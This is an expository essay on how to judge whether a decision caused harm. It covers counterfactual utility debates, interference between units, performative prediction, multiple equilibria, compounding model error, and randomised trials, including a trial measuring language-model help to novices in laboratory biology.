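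The proof covers whether the data *reveal* any harm, but not how much harm there is or how much weight a decision should give to possible undetected harm. If the only evidence is a trial in which 10% of each group died, neither analysis detects harm, but the drug may still be killing one patient in ten. The drug example also gave a clear result because the patients were, as Sarvet and Stensrud put it, exceptionally adept at avoiding whichever option meant certain death.

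### Two guns

Several statisticians have tried to turn "first, do no harm" into a formula by counting a death a treatment causes more heavily than a death it prevents. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) shows what can happen when a decision depends on such a formula.

A player has to fire a gun at himself. The gun has six chambers and one bullet, and he may switch to a gun with seven chambers and one bullet. Switching lowers his chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. Now count +0.5 if switching saves his life and −1 if switching kills him. Someone spins each gun separately, so the two results are independent:

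| What would happen | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|
| He lives with either gun | 30/42 | 0 |
| He dies with either gun | 1/42 | 0 |
| Only the seven-chamber gun spares him | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Only the six-chamber gun spares him | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42. By this rule he should keep the more dangerous gun, which Gelman and Mikhaeil say makes no sense.

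They don't conclude that the rule is always wrong. Suppose a snakebite antidote fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the seventh with a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but with the guns nothing determines in advance who will die, whereas switching antidotes sacrifices particular people who would have been safe. Some would hesitate to do that even to save a slightly larger number.

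They propose treating the outcome of each gun as random for each player, and calculating his chance of survival with each gun *before* applying the weights. The score for switching then becomes positive: 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. For the antidotes, the outcome is still a fixed fact about each person, so the original calculation still applies. Someone has to judge which treatment fits a given case, and the answer may not be obvious. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. The numbers determine in advance which customers would be lost, as the genes determine outcomes for the antidotes, but nobody would care about the difference between the numbers, so it may make sense to treat the losses as random.

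### The defence of counterfactual losses

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the rule looks absurd only because it is wrong for roulette. They apply the same numbers to a bail decision. An arrestee has a 5/6 chance of avoiding a new arrest before trial if the judge releases him, and a 6/7 chance if she imposes cash bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a new arrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who is especially reluctant to cause harm through state coercion might reasonably choose release.

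The example is weaker than it looks. A judge who dislikes coercion can assign a fixed disutility to bail. If it exceeds 1/42 of the value of avoiding an arrest, she will choose release without considering what would have happened to anybody. Koch and colleagues mention that such a disutility could also make the six-chamber gun preferable under an ordinary utility.

Gelman and Mikhaeil said that making utilities depend on what would have happened under other actions violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency conditions for preferences between gambles. A person who violates them can end up in a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave him poorer. Koch and colleagues show that the violation disappears if the description of an outcome includes what would have happened under the other actions. "He lived, and would have died with the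 other gun" is then a different outcome from "he lived, and would have lived anyway", and a person can prefer one to the other without contradicting himself. Adding an axiom that such differences are irrelevant restores ordinary utilities, which depend only on what actually happened. Dawid and Senn's rule satisfies that axiom, and a "do no harm" rule violates it. The result shows that such rules can be consistent, but it isn't a reason to adopt one, since a finer description of outcomes can make many strange preferences consistent.

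A related charge is that harm can rank treatments in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, construct a case with hypothetical treatments for tuberculosis. Koch and colleagues give a simpler one, which works like a set of trick dice. Each option has three equally likely results, here read as scores for a patient's health:

- Treatment A: 2, 4 or 9
- Treatment B: 1, 6 or 8
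- Treatment C: 3, 5 or 7

Treatments A, B and C all average 5. If the results are independent, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. A doctor who always moved to the treatment that leaves fewer patients worse off would go from A to C to B and back to A.

Koch and colleagues answer that choosing A over B and choosing A over C are different situations, so the preferences do not form a circle once the alternative is treated as part of each choice. This is consistent but does little to help a doctor who has all three drugs available. She could score each treatment against the whole set, which removes the circle, but her preference between A and B may then depend on what else is in the set. Or she could choose one baseline action and measure the harm of every treatment against it. Each treatment would then have a single score, so the preferences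 could not form a circle.

Koch and colleagues also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. The original rule only scores life and death, so applying it to probabilities requires a formula, and two formulas that match those scores exactly can lead to opposite choices about the guns. They add that, with two options and under mild conditions, any rule based on survival probabilities alone leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility, so the special concern for harm makes no difference. That is true of the guns, but Gelman and Mikhaeil intended that result and meant to keep the concern for cases where people differ, as with the antidotes.

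### Evidence and values

A little algebra separates the two parts of the dispute. Let a life saved count 1 and a life taken count −*k*. Write *d* for the rise in the survival rate and *h* for the share of people whom the action kills. The share it saves is then *d* + *h*, and the expected score is

(d + h) − k × h = d − (k − 1) × h.

A trial estimates *d*. The share killed, *h*, is a matter of fact (if potential outcomes are facts), but data can usually only put bounds on it. Data have no bearing on *k*, which is how much worse it is to kill than to let die.

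If *k* is 1, *h* disappears from the formula, and the rule is Dawid and Senn's. If *k* is greater than 1, *h* matters, though bounds on it may be enough to make the decision. In the trial of the drug, *d* was 28% and *h* was at most 21%, so if *k* is below 2⅓, the score is positive whatever the true *h*. A doctor who thinks killing is twice as bad as letting die can therefore prescribe the drug on the trial alone. One who thinks it is three times as bad can't tell from the trial what to do. If she used the survey as well, she would treat all the women and none of the men, unless she also asked the men what they would choose. If she treated no men, 28 more in every hundred would die than if she treated them all, and no further data could show her that this was a mistake.

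For the guns, with *k* at 2, switching is the better choice if *h* is below 1/42. From the two death rates alone, *h* could be anything from 0 to 6/42. The separate spins are a good reason to think the results are independent, which would make *h* 5/42. There is no such reason for two drugs that act on the same body, so a decision about them that relies on independence relies on an assumption that a trial cannot test.

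Koch and Imai (2025) prove a general version of this in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. A *counterfactual loss* is a penalty that depends on what would have happened under the other available actions as well as on what did happen. Trial data determine which policy has the lowest expected loss exactly when the loss is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. The roulette score is additive only if *k* is 1. With two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss, but with three or more it may not. For example, a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee can include a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, because the expected penalty depends only on the average result of release among similar people. She can't include a penalty for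 releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes for the same person.

The choice of *k* needs another basis, usually medical ethics. An early version of the reply by Koch and colleagues defended the roulette rule with the example of a physician who prefers standard care out of respect for "do no harm". Mikhaeil responded to that defence in a blog post, *The Application Matters* (2026). He concedes that intuitions about guns may not apply where people really do hold such preferences, but doubts that medicine is such a setting. The maxim is not in the Hippocratic Oath, and Cedric Smith, in a 2005 paper that Mikhaeil cites, traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. The closest Hippocratic instruction to doctors is "to help, or at least to do no harm", which Mikhaeil reads as a commitment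 to each patient rather than a weight in a formula. He thinks statisticians should estimate a treatment's benefits and risks as well as they can and let the patient weigh them.

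## How other people's responses enter the comparison, and how errors spread

A loan decision affects a bakery largely through other people's responses. After a refusal, the landlord may demand a deposit, a hotel that buys a third of the bread may look for a safer supplier, and another lender may or may not step in. After a renewal, the same people might act differently. The toy model of the bakery included all these responses in *c*, the background factor for other gains and losses. Y(renew) does not stand for any particular outcome until somebody specifies how these people would have behaved after a renewal. Statisticians who argue about harm by doctors can mostly ignore other people's responses, because a drug works on the body of the patient who takes it.

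### The loan across the street

The notation Y(renew) assumes that the bakery has one outcome if its loan is renewed, whatever the bank does with other loans. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this condition *no interference*, meaning that one case's potential outcomes do not depend on the actions taken in other cases. In 1980, Rubin combined it with the requirement that an action have no hidden versions, and the two together became known as the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes a later wording by Rubin, which adds that the outcome must be the same whatever mechanism assigns the action. A loan that a court forces the bank to make may not meet this requirement, because suppliers may trust it less than a loan the bank chose to make.

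Infectious disease is the usual example of interference, since one person's vaccination protects others. Competition works in the opposite direction. Suppose many streets each have two bakeries, and a bakery's chance of surviving the year depends on both loans:

| | Other bakery renewed | Other bakery refused |
|---|---|---|
| This bakery renewed | 60% | 90% |
| This bakery refused | 30% | 60% |

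Renewing a bakery's loan raises its chance of survival by 30 percentage points and lowers its neighbour's by the same amount, so 60% of bakeries would survive whether the bank renewed every loan or refused every loan. If the bank decides each renewal by coin toss, 75% of the bakeries with renewed loans survive, compared with 45% of those refused. The trial seems to show that loans raise overall survival by 30 points, even though renewing every loan would not change it.

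Whether the refusal hurt the owner's chances therefore depends on what would have happened to her neighbour's loan. Refusing both loans lowered the owner's chances by 30 points compared with renewing only hers, but made no difference compared with renewing both. A loan officer can make an exception for one bakery, but software that applies one rule to every application would usually need a different rule to reach a different decision, and that rule might also have renewed the neighbour's loan.

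In larger markets, interference often works through prices. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) gives the example of a subsidy for college students. A small trial measures what the subsidy does at the present gap between graduates' wages and other people's. If the government subsidises everybody, there are more graduates, the gap shrinks, and college becomes less worthwhile. The paper cites work from 1998 in which ignoring this effect would put estimates off by a factor of about ten. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) makes the problem manageable by assuming that other people's treatment affects a person only through market prices. Each potential outcome then depends on the person's own treatment and on a list of prices, which is much shorter than a list of everybody else's treatments. The assumption suits bakeries that compete for flour better than it suits two that compete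 for one street. (Experiments that randomise whole towns can measure some spillovers directly.)

### How others read a refusal

Even with no other bakery in town, other lenders can learn something from the refusal. Darmouni (2020), in *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, studied American syndicated loans, where a lender knows its borrowers better than outsiders do. A lender that has to cut back can drop its worst borrowers, so other lenders have reason to be wary of anyone it drops. They have less reason if they know the lender was itself in trouble and had to drop good borrowers. The bakery's chance of finding another loan may therefore depend on why other lenders think the bank refused.

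Lenders also react to what they expect other lenders to do. *Public information and coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2011) examines a reform that forced lenders to share their negative assessments of borrowers. A lender with a poor opinion of a firm learned nothing new about it, but still cut the firm's credit because it expected other lenders to react. An earlier version of the study (Hertzberg and colleagues, 2009) reports that the cuts began when the government announced the reform, before lenders saw each other's assessments. On average, publication increased defaults and permanently reduced firms' debt. A refusal that appears in a public register may therefore have a different outcome from the same refusal kept private, so anyone making a claim about harm has to specify whether the refusal was public or private.

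### When the policy changes the responses

An investigator would naturally estimate these responses from experience. If nine in ten landlords held the rent for tenants whose loans the bank had renewed, she might put the chance at 0.9. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic reason for caution in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists fitted the parameters, θ, of large models of household and firm behaviour to past data, then ran the models with a different tax or monetary policy to see what would happen. This works only if θ stays the same under the new policy. Lucas argued that it generally would not, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect, and what they expect depends on the policy. If λ describes the policy, economists need to know the whole function θ(λ), but data from one policy give only one of its values.

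One of his examples concerns inflation. A seller who sees the price of his product rise can't tell whether people want more of it or whether all prices are rising. He produces more to the extent that the rise surprises him:

output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If s is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output 1% above trend. An economist with data from years when expectations stayed at 2% would see a stable relationship and might conclude that keeping inflation at 4% would keep output 1% above trend. But once sellers expect 4%, the gain is zero. The slope s can also change. Lucas derived it as a constant times τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If σ² rises from τ² to 3τ², the fraction falls from a half to a quarter, because sellers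 learn to attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

Lucas argued that people can adapt too quickly for the old parameters to remain usable even for a while. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households know that their long-run income has hardly changed and keep spending much as before, so the share of after-tax income that they spend jumps at once. He thought economists might be able to forecast responses to a policy change that people understood as a new rule, but not to a series of unexplained decisions.

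For the bakery, the answer depends largely on how far the baseline departs from the bank's usual practice. One more renewal within that practice would not change the landlord's view of renewals. But if the baseline is a system that also renews loans for much weaker firms, landlords would learn that a renewal is no longer a sign of health, and the 0.9 would fall. The size of that fall is an empirical question. Keynesian economists, for instance, doubted that shifts of this kind explained much of the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s.

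### Forecasts that make themselves true

The bank's decision may rest on a forecast, and a forecast can change what it predicts. Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) expresses the idea as a *distribution map*, D(θ), which takes a model's parameters and returns the distribution of data that results from deploying it. An ordinary accuracy test uses existing data, but a deployed model has to predict data from D(θ), which it helped to produce.

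Suppose that suppliers and other lenders see the bank's forecast, *f*, of the chance that a bakery will close, and that the true chance is 0.2 + 0.5*f*. If the bank forecasts 0.4, suppliers tighten their terms and 40% of such bakeries close. The forecast is exactly right, but if the bank had forecast zero, only 20% would have closed. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of this kind is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable. So even if the firms a bank refused failed as often as it had forecast, that doesn't prove they would have failed anyway. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that a firm can also use predictions to steer outcomes towards its own goals.

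Records may not show how much of the failure the forecast caused. If software computes the forecast *f* from a firm's accounts by a fixed rule, two firms with the same accounts always get the same forecast, so nobody can compare otherwise identical firms with different forecasts.

When lenders respond to a forecast, either of two opposite forecasts can turn out to be correct. Suppose lenders abandon any bakery whose forecast chance of closing is above 50%, and that 90% of abandoned bakeries close but only 10% of the others do. A forecast of either 90% or 10% would then be accurate.

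### More than one "otherwise"

The same thing can happen without a forecast. Suppose that, even with its loan renewed, the bakery needs a new oven to survive, and two other lenders would each have to put up £10,000. Either lender makes money only if the other one lends too:

| | Second lender lends | Second lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First lender lends | each gains £1,000 | the first loses £10,000 |
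| First lender refuses | the second loses £10,000 | neither gains or loses |

If each lender expects the other to lend, both lend and the bakery survives, but if each expects the other to refuse, both refuse and it closes. Both results are *equilibria*, meaning neither lender could do better by changing its decision alone. In a third equilibrium, each lends with probability 10/11, which leaves the other indifferent between lending and refusing, and the bakery gets its oven about 83% of the time.

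The bank renews the loan in all three, so specifying the baseline action does not settle what would have happened. Better data on the lenders' costs and profits would not settle it either, since the table may already describe those perfectly. The model lacks each lender's expectation about the other, which neither lender had to form because the counterfactual year never happened.

*Self-Fulfilling Credit Market Freezes* (2011) describes the same problem across a whole economy, where firms do better when other firms can borrow. If conditions are bad enough, banks refuse to lend whatever they expect of each other, and if conditions are good enough, they all lend. In between, the economy can have either normal lending or a freeze, depending on what banks expect of each other. So it may be clear what would have happened otherwise to a hopeless bakery or a thriving one, but not to one in the middle.

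Shared decisions also make it easy to deny responsibility. If both lenders refused, each can truthfully say that its own £10,000 would not have saved the bakery, given the other's refusal. Comparing what happened with a case in which both lend shows that the two refusals together closed the bakery.

Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, developed a way to report such uncertainty without picking an equilibrium. Their method tracks four sources of uncertainty. For given payoffs, the model may allow several outcomes, so the prediction is a set of outcomes. Some influences on the decision makers are unobserved, so the prediction becomes a probability distribution over sets. The data may fit many different payoffs, each with its own distribution, and a finite sample leaves it uncertain which payoffs fit. They applied the method to airlines' decisions about which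 markets to serve, and the computations took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

The analyst still has to choose a *solution concept*, a rule that says which combinations of decisions are possible. Kline and Tamer allow one rule for the data and another for the counterfactual. Lenders who have dealt with each other for years may have settled into an equilibrium, but there is less reason to expect one soon after an unfamiliar policy begins. Some games have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Suppose three chains are each considering a shop in the bakery's town. A opens only if B stays out, B only if C stays out, and C only if A stays out. If A opens, C stays out, so B opens, and A should have stayed out. If A stays out, C opens, so B stays out, and A should have opened. An analyst who excludes randomised decisions therefore cannot predict what the bakery's rivals would do.

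### What people's choices reveal

Economists often infer how people would respond from choices those people have already made. In a *dynamic discrete choice model*, someone repeatedly picks from a short list of options, such as staying in business or closing, while taking the future into account. The choices show how much more people value one option than another, but not what either option is worth alone. This limitation matters for some counterfactuals and not for others.

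Suppose owners' choices show that keeping a shop open for one more year is worth £1,000 more to them than closing now. An owner who closes sells the shop, and she counts money received next year at 90% of its value. Two accounts fit the choices equally well:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from one more year | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| Sale value of the shop | £0 | £20,000 |
| Advantage of staying open a year | £1,000 | 3,000 + 18,000 − 20,000 = £1,000 |
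| The same, with a £2,000 grant for staying open | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| The same, with no grant, if the shop has a 50% risk of losing its sale value | £1,000 | 3,000 + 9,000 − 20,000 = −£8,000 |

An investigator can predict the response to the grant without knowing which account is true. But the response to the risk, which might come from a landlord who is now as likely as not to end the lease, depends on the account. Under account A the owner stays, while under account B she sells at once.

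Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, showed that data can determine some counterfactuals even when they don't determine the model. These include changes that add a known amount to the payoff of an action, like the grant, but generally not changes to how the future unfolds. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) describes the group of such counterfactuals as narrow. Researchers commonly make assumptions about what the data don't determine, such as that a firm gets nothing when it leaves a market. If that assumption is wrong, the error can reverse the predicted effect of a subsidy for new firms.

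The 2026 paper instead computes bounds under weaker assumptions, such as costs being positive. It revisits a study in which subsidies for export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies for the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking holds under several weaker assumptions, but only if what a firm recovers when it stops exporting does not vary with its circumstances. Without that condition, subsidies for starting to export could rank first.

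Other people's responses make the problem worse, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, show with two firms that repeatedly decide whether to be active in a market. In model 1, a firm earns money when it is alone and loses money when both are active. In model 2, a firm's payoff is zero unless both are active. With the right numbers the two models imply exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data on the firms' decisions could distinguish them. The economists then raise the cost of entry by 0.25 in both:

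| Chance that a firm enters an empty market | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| After it, if the rival keeps its old strategy | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| After it, once both firms have adjusted | 0.634 | 0.516 |

If the rival's strategy is fixed, the higher cost acts like a negative grant, and the models' predictions agree. If the rival responds, each firm faces a different future, and the predictions differ even on whether entry rises or falls. The example uses a rule to select among equilibria, so multiple equilibria don't explain the difference.

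Model 2 is an odd description of a market, since a firm with no competitor earns nothing. Most economists would reject it, but for reasons that come from outside the data. The economists conjecture, without a general proof, that all practically relevant counterfactuals in such games have the same problem. Extra data can help, as in a study of bulk shipping that *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes.

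### Multiplying the estimates

Suppose an investigator accepts all these assumptions and writes down a probability for each response. With a renewal, the bakery survives if the landlord holds the rent, a large customer stays, and no rival opens. After a refusal, it also needs another lender to provide the same sum. Each probability takes for granted that the responses listed above it went the bakery's way, so she can multiply them:

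| | Model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord holds the rent | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Large customer stays | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No rival opens | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Another lender steps in (needed only after a refusal) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bakery survives after a renewal | 0.648 | 0.448 |
| Bakery survives after a refusal | 0.324 | 0.314 |
| Harm from refusal | 0.324 | 0.134 |

Harm here means the drop in the chance of survival. If a regulator forbids decisions that lower that chance by more than 0.2, the refusal exceeds the limit in the model but not in reality. None of the four estimates looks absurd. Three are off by 0.1 and one by 0.2, and errors of this size are hard to avoid when guessing how a landlord would have behaved over a year in circumstances that never occurred.

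Let *s* be the chance that the landlord, the customer and the potential rival all act in the bakery's favour, and *q* the chance of another lender. The harm is *s* − *sq*, or *s*(1 − *q*). Correcting only *s* would give 0.448 × 0.5 = 0.224, which is still over the limit, while correcting only *q* would give 0.648 × 0.3 = 0.194, which is just under it. For this limit, the lender who appears only after a refusal therefore matters more than the three people who appear in both branches.

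The error in the estimated harm equals the error in the renewal branch minus the error in the refusal branch. The model overstates survival by 0.200 after a renewal and by 0.010 after a refusal, so it overstates the harm by 0.190. If the true *q* had been 0.28, survival after a refusal would have been 0.125. The model would then have overstated survival in both branches by about 0.2, and its estimate of the harm would have been almost exactly right. If a loan from another lender had been certain, survival after a refusal would have been 0.448. The model would then have overstated survival after a renewal and understated it after a refusal, and the two errors would have added up to 0.324, the whole of the estimated harm.

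Errors cancel when they shift both branches by the same amount. In the toy model, a mistake about *c* changes year-end cash equally in both branches, so the £20,000 loan still makes a £20,000 difference. But the mistake can change whether the loan affects the bakery's survival, which is what matters to the owner. With *c* at −4, in units of £10,000, the bakery closes either way. With *c* at −2, it ends the year £10,000 short without the loan and £10,000 ahead with it.

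### From one step to fifty

A simulation of the bakery's year might predict each week from the state of the week before. The *total variation error* of a step is the largest error in the model's probability for any event at that step, given the state before it. If this error is at most *e* at each of *H* steps, the model's probability for any event over all *H* steps is off by at most *H* × *e*.

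The proof replaces the real process with the model's predictions one step at a time, working from the last step back to the first. Each substitution changes the probability of the event by at most *e*, and after *H* substitutions only the model remains. This is a version of the *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002.

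A comparison involves two branches, so the difference between them may be off by 2*He*, where *H* is the number of steps and *e* is the model's total variation error at each step. With *e* at 0.01 and *H* at 50, each branch may be off by 0.5 and the difference by 1. That bound is useless for estimating harm, because two values between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee that the difference is off by at most 0.1 over 50 steps, the model would need a total variation error of at most 0.001 at every step.

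The simple bound is somewhat too high because it can count the same probability as wrong more than once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks how much the predicted and real distributions still overlap. At least a share 1 − *e* of the overlap survives each step, so the error after *H* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*. With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.395 for each branch and twice as much, 0.79, for the difference.

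Errors can reach this limit. Suppose a model predicts that the bakery is certain to stay open, when it actually has a 1% chance of closing each week. The model is off by only one percentage point a week, but after 50 weeks only 60.5% of such bakeries are still open. Now suppose the model makes this mistake for renewed bakeries and also predicts a 1% weekly chance of closing for refused bakeries, which are actually certain to stay open. It then predicts that refusal lowers survival by 39.5 percentage points, when refusal actually raises it by the same amount.

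If the investigator counts weeks of trading rather than survival, errors build up faster, because a business that closes early also loses every later week. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the original lemma's bound grows with the square of the effective time horizon. For 50 weeks and the same *e*, the older approach allows an error of 12.25 weeks of trading in each branch, and Lobel and Parr's allows about 10.5.

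These are worst cases. A model may underestimate the bakery's prospects one week and overestimate them the next, in which case much of the error cancels out. Errors don't cancel this way if the model consistently underestimates how nervous landlords get. An investigator can't use the lemma to determine which kind of model she has, so she needs measurements of how well it predicts people's behavior.

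### A good record on the branch that happened

The obvious check is to compare the model's predictions with what happened, but this is possible only for the action that somebody took, and the result can be misleading. In the worked example, the model predicts that a bakery has a 32.4% chance of survival after a refusal, and the true figure is 31.4%. An auditor who followed 1,000 refused bakeries would expect 324 survivors and find about 314, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. She would pass the model, although its predicted survival rate after a renewal is 20 percentage points too high. The model predicts responses from landlords, customers and rivals that are too favorable to the bakery, and responses from other lenders that are not favorable enough. These errors offset each other only after a refusal, because that is the only case in which the other lenders matter.

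Forecasters can also correct their models as new data arrive. Lucas noted that the economic forecasters of his time regularly adjusted their equations when recent predictions had all been too high or all too low. The adjustments improved their short-term forecasts, but he argued that this success was no evidence about the accuracy of simulations of other policies. Similarly, a bank forecasting a bakery's finances for next week can start from last week's accounts. A simulation of how the year would have gone if the bank had renewed the bakery's loan has to run for 50 weeks without any accounts to correct it.

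*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's error into two parts. *Response error* is a mistake about what happens in a given state, such as how a landlord treats a tenant who is a month behind with the rent. *State-displacement error* occurs when the simulator is in the wrong state. For example, it may correctly predict how the landlord treats a late tenant when the real tenant would have paid on time. New accounts of events keep correcting displacement error in the branch that happened, but there are none for the branch that didn't. A model can therefore predict accurately from week to week in the first branch and still drift a long way in the second.

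A small error in predicting how refused bakeries respond does not show that the error is small for renewed ones, which may get into situations that the records hardly cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this. It takes the model's error on the collected data and adds a term for how far the policy being evaluated differs from the policy that produced those data. For the bakery, that term is small if the bank has often renewed loans for similar firms, and large if its system nearly always refuses them.

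## What randomised experiments can check

An auditor who follows only bakeries that were refused a loan renewal can't tell whether a model is right about renewed ones. If the bank renewed loans by lottery, she could check the model's predictions for both groups. In the worked example, the model predicted that 64.8% of bakeries would survive after a renewal, but the true figure was 44.8%. Among 1,000 bakeries renewed by lottery, about 448 would survive instead of the predicted 648, a gap far too large to be due to chance. A randomised trial like this checks only averages, and only for the people, period and scale it covers.

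### Why drawing lots works

Four bakeries are enough to show the principle. Suppose somebody could see both potential outcomes of each:

| Bakery | If renewed | If refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | closed |
| 2 | open | closed |
| 3 | open | open |
| 4 | closed | closed |

Three of the four would survive with a loan and one would survive without it, so the average effect of renewal is 50 percentage points. The bank has money for two loans. There are six ways to hand them out, and each shows the bank only one outcome per bakery:

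| Loans go to | Renewed and open | Refused and open | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 and 3 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 3 and 4 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

The last column averages 50 points, which is the true effect. If the bank picks the pair at random, every row is equally likely, so its estimate is right on average, though any single estimate may be far off. With thousands of bakeries, large errors become rare. A loan officer who is good at spotting promising firms might choose bakeries 1 and 3 every time. She would conclude that the effect is 100 points, and repeating her method in similar towns would give the same wrong answer.

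The lottery works because the draw is unrelated to how a bakery would fare under either action. The renewed bakeries are therefore a random sample of all the bakeries, and their survival rate estimates what the rate would be if every bakery were renewed. Likewise, the survival rate of the refused bakeries estimates what the rate would be if every bakery were refused. The method doesn't require anyone to know or model why bakeries fail.

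An average effect depends on the mix of cases, however. In the earlier example, renewal raised survival by 40 points on high streets and lowered it by 20 in villages, an average gain of 10 points with half the bakeries in each. In a region where 80% of bakeries are in villages, the same two effects average out to a loss of 8 points (0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 20). An investigator can reweight the results like this if she knows which characteristics matter and the trial recorded them. Reweighting can't account for a change over time that nobody in the trial lived through, such as a recession.

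### Help for novices in a laboratory

For AI systems, the change over time is often a new model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial prompted by the worry that language models could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that can be misused. Models were already outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but no trial of any size had shown whether that ability helps beginners with practical work.

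The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on a series of tasks. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, while the other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Before the work began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of a core sequence of three tasks as the main outcome.

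Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These small numbers fit a wide range of true effects, from models cutting the chance of success by three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. The planners had assumed success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, while subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial gives good evidence against the forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

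Other results looked better for the models. In one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the analysis left out people who had missed more than a few sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference passed the threshold. But people attended or missed sessions after the lottery had assigned them to groups, and having a model may have affected who kept coming. The people remaining in the two groups might then differ, so the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

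Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the study, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate rose above 1 because the model also used the other results, on the assumption that the tasks have something in common. That assumption may well be reasonable, since people with language models also got further through the intermediate steps, but random assignment does not establish it.

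### The bounds for one participant

Someone assessing the danger may want to know what share of people would have succeeded only with a model's help. With success rates of 5.2% with a model and 6.6% without one, that share is between 0% and 5.2%, using the bounds derived earlier for the bank's lottery.

A share of zero would mean that everyone who finished with a model would have finished without one. At the upper end, all four finishers needed the model, and anyone who could have finished without a model would not have finished with one.

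This range treats the sample proportions as the true rates. The group with a model had only 77 people, so a standard 95% interval for its true success rate extends up to about 13%, and the upper limit on the share rises with it.

The trial cannot narrow the probability that any one of the four finishers would have failed without a model, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the forecasters had been right about the two rates, that probability would have been at least 15 in 27, or 56%, so the model would more likely than not have made the difference for any given finisher. The result for the single task with the 13.5-point gap is intermediate. At the sample rates, between 20% and 65% of those who succeeded at it with a model would have failed without one.

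The trial measured the effect of having access to the models. Some participants with access hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. Access may be the right action to study for a company deciding whether to offer a product. The result is less informative about a determined person who has practised with the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The participants had mid-2025 models, and a trial that runs for a summer and then needs months of analysis will usually describe models that people have since replaced.

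### Asking people what difference it made

A survey that asks people how they would have done without AI is cheaper than a trial and draws on their knowledge of their own work, but it relies on opinions that can shift over time. In the laboratory, between the second week and the eighth, people without language models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had one came to think it was helping less.

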